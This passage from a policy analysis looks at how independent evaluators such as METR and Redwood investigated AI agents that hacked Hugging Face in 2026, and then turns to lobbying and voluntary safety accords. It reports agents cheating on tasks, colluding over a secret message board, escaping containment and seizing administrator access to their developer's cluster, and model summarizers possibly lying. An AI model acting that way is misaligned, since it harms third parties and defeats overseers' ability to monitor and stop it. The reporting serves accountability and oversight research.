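METR also relied on OpenAI for some of its evidence. Its main test estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust and instead based its conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

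METR was also reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of bad behaviour, and that the company had told METR about them. Weeks later, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined an attack on another company, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. The attack took place during a test with reduced safeguards, and a different model did most of it. Still, an evaluator who hears about incidents from the company can weigh only those that the company has noticed and decided to share.

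### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they cooperated, reached the internet and also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

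OpenAI agreed on terms with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in their data.

The extra visits gave the investigators much more complete data. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts (each a record of what one agent did and how it reasoned), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. That kind of search would miss agents that used the same secret message board without obviously attacking anyone. By the end of the third visit, OpenAI had supplied a second set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. To check for gaps, the investigators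 took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board in the week of the attack.

The evaluators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack either. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

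METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It needed them because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found these agents unreliable, suspected that their summaries were too favorable to the attackers, and could not rule out that they had lied. The credits were a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would have been, because METR couldn't spend them on salaries or rent. The dependence on OpenAI's model is a bigger weakness, although the investigators could not have covered so much material in six days without AI help. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI similarly pays for computing and equipment but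 not for the work.

### Questions and dates that OpenAI left out

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. METR had proposed similar questions in an earlier post about how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR answered that it had, because many of the tasks were impossible and this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

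METR's earlier post had also proposed three questions that the agreement left out:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it

The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. A regulator would probably want to know about these first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, covers several of them, and describes how cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. But METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was out of scope, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the causes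 and remedies.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. Press reports wrongly described the agreed period as a single week, though virtually all the transcripts did come from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to an internal service, and 13 July because that was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR had no remit to check the reason for the start date, but its transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the reason for the end date.

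An end date based on Hugging Face makes sense only if the attack on Hugging Face was the whole incident. But between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. This may be the most important part for people who worry about losing control of AI, because agents that control their developer's computers might interfere with its ability to watch or stop them. It also affects how far readers can trust the rest of the evidence, because OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators on 20 July, after the agents had gained this access. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the records but could not rule it out, and it had no transcripts from those last days.

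METR nonetheless praised OpenAI as "very forthcoming" and said the exercise set "a strong precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI was forthcoming once it had fixed the scope. It had no duty to let anybody in, its own investigation was still under way, and it answered a complaint about incomplete data by handing over more. The narrow scope also had a practical benefit, since three people who were already struggling with 1,300 transcripts would have learned less about each event if they had also had to cover May, June and the rest of July. But more people or more time could have eased that problem, and OpenAI could have arranged a second investigation of the days it left out.

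### Redactions, and the value of the next invitation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public version of METR's report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

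METR dealt with this by stating at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. This safeguard is useful and takes little effort. Readers still can't see what is missing, but they know that the people who saw it think the conclusions stand without it.

Evaluators are also influenced, less visibly, by wanting to be invited back. In a footnote, METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies. During the investigation, it was aware that it might "incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on matters other than confidentiality. In June, by contrast, METR had said that OpenAI's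 review led to no changes of tone.

An evaluator can feel this pressure even if the company makes no threat and the evaluator doesn't care about its own income. Suppose METR would lose access to the next five incidents if it published a harsh paragraph. Someone who cared only about public safety might soften the paragraph, because five more investigations are worth more than one harsh passage. Other companies may also decide whether to invite investigators based on how OpenAI fared. Readers can't tell whether a sentence is mild because the finding was mild or because the evaluator softened it, and METR deserves credit for telling them so. The pressure would be much weaker if evaluators had a legal right to return.

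### Incidents that outsiders made public

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the break-in the next day. It told the public on 21 July, only two days after the alert, but took longer to release details. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on, and the next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August.

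The public waited longer to learn what happened before July. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the company's security staff dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, and testing resumed. By this account, the company failed to pass on what some of its staff knew. The public heard nothing about the May events until after the attack, though the account isn't evidence of deliberate concealment.

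Outside researchers later discovered that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used an abandoned German website to communicate for weeks, leaving nearly 20,000 posts, according to a letter to Altman from US senator Richard Blumenthal. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about this by June, months before the public did, and took steps to cut off access. METR's investigation wasn't designed to find such a case, because the agreement excluded the question of a wider pattern.

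Blumenthal (2026) sent the letter on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. He has proposed a law that would require independent audits, so he had a political interest in the failings of voluntary ones. His questions were specific, however. He asked for:

- a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation
- a list of the websites and other channels that the agents had used to coordinate
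- the reasons for the limited dates, and whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested
- the date on which OpenAI learned that its agents might be using other sites, and why it hadn't disclosed this
- the date on which the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about the breaches, and any of its recommendations that OpenAI had rejected

METR's and OpenAI's reports of 26 August already covered some of this. They explain why OpenAI chose the dates it did, show that the investigators received more data when they asked for it, and date the first internal sighting of a message board to late May. But they don't include a full list of incidents or websites, which matters more. Blumenthal cited an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while".

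In his letter, Blumenthal also raised a problem that better access alone wouldn't solve. The investigators could follow the agents' motives because they could read the raw chain of thought. If a model does more of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read, even an evaluator who receives every transcript will learn less. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September, as "less monitorable", and Blumenthal reported warnings from safety researchers that technical changes to the model could make this kind of investigation harder to repeat. He asked OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of those changes on oversight.

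### The promise of "employee-like access"

On 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. This is an ambitious promise, because employees at an AI company can usually talk to colleagues without permission, read internal discussions and notice problems they weren't asked to look for.

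Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix findings before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because attackers can exploit an unfixed weakness. The delay is harder to justify when a finding concerns a company's judgement or honesty. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

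On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. One of them, METR, had recently worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's monitoring.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
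| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with public results only on released models |

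These terms are clearly better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will receive access to things like source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. He also quotes Apollo's summary of its agreement, under which OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce can ask for more access during its stay, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings.

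The access still isn't what Altman promised, and Transluce says its own is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish what it finds about any such model. If it found that one of these models behaved like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the committee but not the public.

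The terms also restrict Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it hard for an engineer who is worried about the company to confide in Apollo. Apollo is also limited in what it can publish from approved conversations. If an engineer says that OpenAI skipped a safety check, for example, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and hearsay, but also gives it some control over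 true statements that are hard to prove.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed him, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has a dispute with the company, but he knows better than most people what the investigators needed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a second assessment in early 2027 with broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

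Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for inviting credible evaluators when nobody forced it to, but the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge in his view. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a commitment under a White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. That could mean the company is backing away from the pledge, or that it sees the pilot as a first step. The plan for early 2027 gives some support to the second interpretation.

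One evaluator, Apollo, has already complained about its access to OpenAI. Apollo had announced that it would look at training, testing and internal use. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". The report is brief and second-hand, and the pilot was less than three weeks old. If it is accurate, the two disagree about the basic scope of the work, and Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that worked against the company. Apollo's right to describe the limits in public will then be valuable, because it can at least explain why it has no answer.

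### Access at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The most direct comparison between companies is METR's early 2026 study of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and the companies approved which non-public information the public report could include. The study looked at each company as a whole, whether or not the company was about to release a model, so it avoided the main weakness of testing before release.

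Despite the companies' control over confidential details, METR found that AI models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which the models would run without permission and pursue their own goals, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains. This is good evidence that company approval doesn't always produce flattering reports. Still, a finding that applies equally to four rivals harms each of them less than a finding about one company would.

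Anthropic has gone further than that shared minimum in some respects. The study also drew on David Rein's test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR, it prompted worry about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds better AI by itself, and some calls for new regulation. Anthropic let an evaluator study a sensitive subject and publish a result that caused political trouble. But the result also had some appeal for Anthropic, since investors may like to hear that a company's AI makes its researchers much faster. Letting an evaluator report that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety rules would be a harder test of the company's openness.

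Google DeepMind and Meta gave METR the same basic kinds of access for the joint study, but that doesn't show how either would treat investigators after a serious incident of its own. OpenAI has faced that situation, and its evaluators have published their terms in unusual detail. This makes OpenAI easier to criticise than a company whose agreements stay private, so the criticism alone doesn't establish that its terms are the worst.

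## Lobbying on AI laws and the use of voluntary commitments

Outside evaluators work inside AI companies under agreements that a company can decline to renew. A law could take that choice away, so companies care a great deal about what legislators write. They can influence it in at least five ways:

- **Opposing a bill.** OpenAI did this with California's SB 1047 in 2024.
- **Narrowing its duties.** In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. TIME reported a year later that some of the amendments OpenAI suggested had ended up in the text of the EU's AI Act.
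- **Asking for one federal law that overrides state laws.** Lawyers call this preemption.
- **Funding candidates**, or groups that campaign for and against them.
- **Offering voluntary commitments**, which may persuade lawmakers that they don't need a statute.

Companies often combine lobbying with voluntary commitments. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that the federal government free AI developers from state laws and work with them through a voluntary partnership. Neither practice is improper in itself. Developers are often the people who know when a legal duty is unworkable, and legislators need to hear that from them.

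### SB 1047 and the fight over it

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, which few if any models had reached. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. It would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required outside audits and incident reports and protected whistleblowers. If a violation led to serious harm, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power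 used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon also argued that rules for frontier AI affect national security and should come from the federal government. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it just by moving elsewhere. He agreed that Congress should ideally act but doubted that it would.

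Meta objected mainly to how the bill treated models that anyone can download and modify. It argued that developers can't control what strangers do with such models, and that holding developers responsible would discourage them from releasing models openly. This problem was real, and an amendment only partly addressed it by shifting responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. Google also objected to the bill.

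Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies for harm they caused rather than sue them beforehand over poor precautions, and it wanted the bill to drop a planned new regulator. Wiener accepted several of its proposals. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, said that California should probably pass it.

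Anthropic's amendments weakened the bill by removing most of the state's power to seek penalties before a disaster. They also addressed some of the critics' objections and won the bill a supporter among the companies it would regulate.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI employees who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June, replied to Kwon in a public letter the next day. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely and honestly, and that its opposition to the bill disappointed but did not surprise them. They noted that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. OpenAI said they had misrepresented its position. Altman had proposed a federal licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, and supporting federal licensing is consistent with opposing a state liability law. But OpenAI had no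 good answer to Saunders and Kokotajlo's other argument, that waiting for Congress meant waiting indefinitely.

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons more accessible or enable attacks on critical infrastructure, and that testing for such dangers was "feasible and appropriate". The signatories were a small fraction of the companies' staff, so the letter doesn't show what most employees thought. It is still useful evidence against the suggestion that the duties were impractical, because it came from people who did this kind of work.

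Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This was almost the opposite of the companies' complaint. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The companies got the result they wanted, but his stated reasons don't show how much their lobbying contributed.

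Newsom asked three experts for a report on what to do instead of SB 1047. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly argued against the bill. The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, did not endorse any particular bill, but it recommended a "trust but verify" approach with more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation.

### Company positions on later state laws

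California's SB 53, which Wiener wrote after the veto, was much easier for companies to accept. It requires large developers to report incidents and to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not ban the release of dangerous models or impose a general duty of reasonable care.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, suggested that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the US government. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Some of the open opposition came from trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, whose backers include Google. A company that stays quiet about a bill may still be helping to fund the campaign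 against it through a trade group.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Anthropic took no formal position at that stage, but its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed the act and asked Congress for a national law.

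In Illinois the two companies disagreed more sharply. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported a bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. In July the state instead enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Readers can't infer a company's view of compulsory audits from its position on the liability shield.

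Support for SB 53 and the final RAISE Act is only weak evidence that a company wants strong oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published safety frameworks before California required one, so the laws mostly required them to continue what they were already doing. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is stronger evidence, because the bill would have protected Anthropic from lawsuits too.

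### Spending on lobbying and elections

In 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying the federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported around $3 million. Meta's figure covers everything it lobbies on, including children's safety and privacy, so not all of it was spent on AI.

More money goes to elections than to lobbying. Much of the election money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

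| Group | Main known donors | Amount | Position on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway; the AI company Perplexity | The group said it raised more than $125 million in 2025 | Wants one national framework instead |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Opposes overriding them without stronger federal safeguards |
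| Meta's own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | About $65 million planned by February 2026 | Support state candidates friendly to the AI industry |

These amounts date from before most of the 2026 campaign, so they understate what the groups spent by the November midterm elections. The Brockmans gave $25 million of their own money, not OpenAI's, to Leading the Future in 2025. That distinction matters legally but may matter less to a legislator deciding whether to antagonize OpenAI's president.

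Leading the Future's first public target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group says it favours regulation if the rules are national. Opposing the sponsor of a state safety law fits that aim, but it also shows other legislators that writing such a law could bring a very expensive campaign against them, whatever the donors intended.

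Public First Action, led by two former members of Congress, supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's donation, like Brockman's, gives the donor influence over rules it will have to follow. Anthropic asks for stricter rules, but it still has a commercial interest in which ones legislators choose.

### Attempts to override state laws

The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the measure as too blunt. In July the Senate removed the measure from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add a similar one to a defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts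 to override those laws.

The White House then sent Congress a National Policy Framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator. In July, the entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the framework as proposed but not enacted.

On 4 June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft AI bill. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption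 of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write some existing federal programmes into law.

By September, senators were negotiating a stronger version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. This is very close to what SB 1047 would have done, but at the federal level, where OpenAI had said such rules belonged.

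No federal statute has replaced the state laws so far. California's is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House framework and the Senate draft would both override state laws, but the framework creates no regulator, while the Senate draft would let officials stop a release. A company's support for "a single federal law" therefore reveals little unless the company also says what that law should contain.

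### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

While Congress negotiated, the White House obtained a voluntary agreement. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another.

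The accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to "four layers" of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
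2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties now.

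Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The agreement to involve the board and an outside auditor could still matter at a company with weaker arrangements. It may also have encouraged OpenAI to start its November pilot, although Altman had already pledged access.

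Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The text states no consequences for a breach, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), so a company that breaks its word may suffer in reputation but faces no penalty under the accord. Trump said that about ten people would watch over the arrangement and that he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials of that rank can put a lot of informal pressure on a company, but the accord doesn't give them the power to fine it.

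A company that breaks the accord could still face action under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, argued that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect safety. Critics replied that those laws apply only after harm has occurred. A case would also be difficult because the accord calls for "robust" controls without defining how robust they must be, so a company could present almost any serious effort as compliance.

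The pact leaves open most of the questions that decided how much METR learned about OpenAI, including who chooses the auditor, which records the auditor may read and whether the public sees the results. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, makes this criticism in a Brookings Institution essay, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), objecting that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the external auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, not to the company's leaders. That change would solve much of the problem, because an agency could receive a critical report without the company's approval.

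*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues more broadly that a company that polices itself "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Its authors support AI whistleblowers and were writing about OpenAI in particular, so their account comes from one side. But OpenAI was slow to disclose what its agents had done, which supports the first half of the claim.

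The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was still under discussion. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as settled, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump had said the same day that he would never stifle the technology. The midterms were five weeks away, and three-quarters of Americans had told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies had done too little to prevent major damage, so an agreement without new regulation was obviously useful to him politically.

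In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden White House a set of safety commitments. These were non-binding and covered only future models more powerful than those already available, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. Fifteen companies had joined by the end of the year, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Biden built on the commitments with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. Voluntary commitments therefore did lead to binding duties, as the 2026 accord says they might again, but the duties lasted less than fifteen months because they rested on an order and not a statute.

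### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise when circumstances change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. This unilateral commitment was the best-known part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic removed it when it revised the policy in February 2026.

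Anthropic gave three main reasons for its new policy, the most important of which was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also said that the science of testing models had not produced the clear thresholds it had hoped for, and that governments had done less than it expected.

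The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, and to seek outside review of the reports in some cases. It also said it would delay development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant, but Anthropic itself would judge whether both conditions were met.

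The reasoning is plausible, and Anthropic may have been right to change its policy openly instead of keeping a promise it no longer meant to honour. But the original promise was valuable mainly because it would bind Anthropic when stopping was expensive, and competition makes stopping expensive. Anthropic weakened the promise before it had forced a long pause. The episode is therefore good evidence that a commitment that only the company enforces may not hold under close competition, even at a company that takes the danger seriously.

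SB 53 solves only part of this problem. California can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its published framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

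Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to go faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Anthropic has kept competing while calling for a slowdown. It argues that a safety-minded company at the frontier can influence the others. That argument would justify continuing to compete under almost any conditions, so outsiders have reason to ask for a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's own judgement. This doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, most of which never made an equally strict promise to pause.

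### What a company's opposition reveals about its motives

A company that opposes a safety bill may want to avoid scrutiny, or it may think the bill is bad. Companies usually make three arguments that a bill is bad, and each is stronger against some bills than others.

The argument that regulation slows innovation is strongest against laws that can delay a release or make a developer liable for what other people do with its model. SB 1047 could have done both. Its $100 million threshold meant that it did not directly threaten most start-ups, though it could have affected those that build on large open models. The argument is much weaker against a law such as SB 53, because publishing a document and reporting an accident hardly slow research.

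Conflicting state rules are expensive for developers. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that states harmonise their laws to reduce the burden. But a company can solve this problem by asking states to copy one another's laws, as New York largely did when it rewrote the RAISE Act. Congress doesn't need to cancel state laws before it has agreed on a replacement. OpenAI can't have wanted only consistency, because its 2025 proposal would have replaced binding state laws with voluntary cooperation.

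Competition with China is the argument that Trump finds most persuasive. He described the race as having a winner and a loser, with no second place. If a rule slowed American companies by a year and Chinese ones ignored it, China could gain a serious advantage. But a 15-day deadline for reporting an accident wouldn't make anyone lose the lead, and rules that prevent model theft would help keep American models from China. SB 1047's security requirements would have provided some of that protection.

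Companies have also supported some binding rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Musk endorsed SB 1047, Amodei proposed mandatory testing, and OpenAI backed a California bill in 2024 that would have required labels on AI-generated content. These cases are consistent with two explanations, that companies accept rules that place little burden on them and that they accept rules that would bind their competitors equally.

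The Senate draft could help distinguish between these explanations. It would apply nationwide, so a company couldn't object to conflicting state rules, and it would bind every American competitor. If a company has spent two years asking for federal regulation and then works to remove the power to block unsafe models, it would need another reason. Competition with China could be that reason, but the company would then have to explain how much delay it expects and why a narrower blocking power wouldn't solve the problem.

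## Contracts, shares and careers that discourage employees from speaking

Legislators and journalists who doubt a company's account of its own safety could ask its employees. But contracts often limit what they can say, and even employees legally free to speak may risk their savings or careers by doing so.

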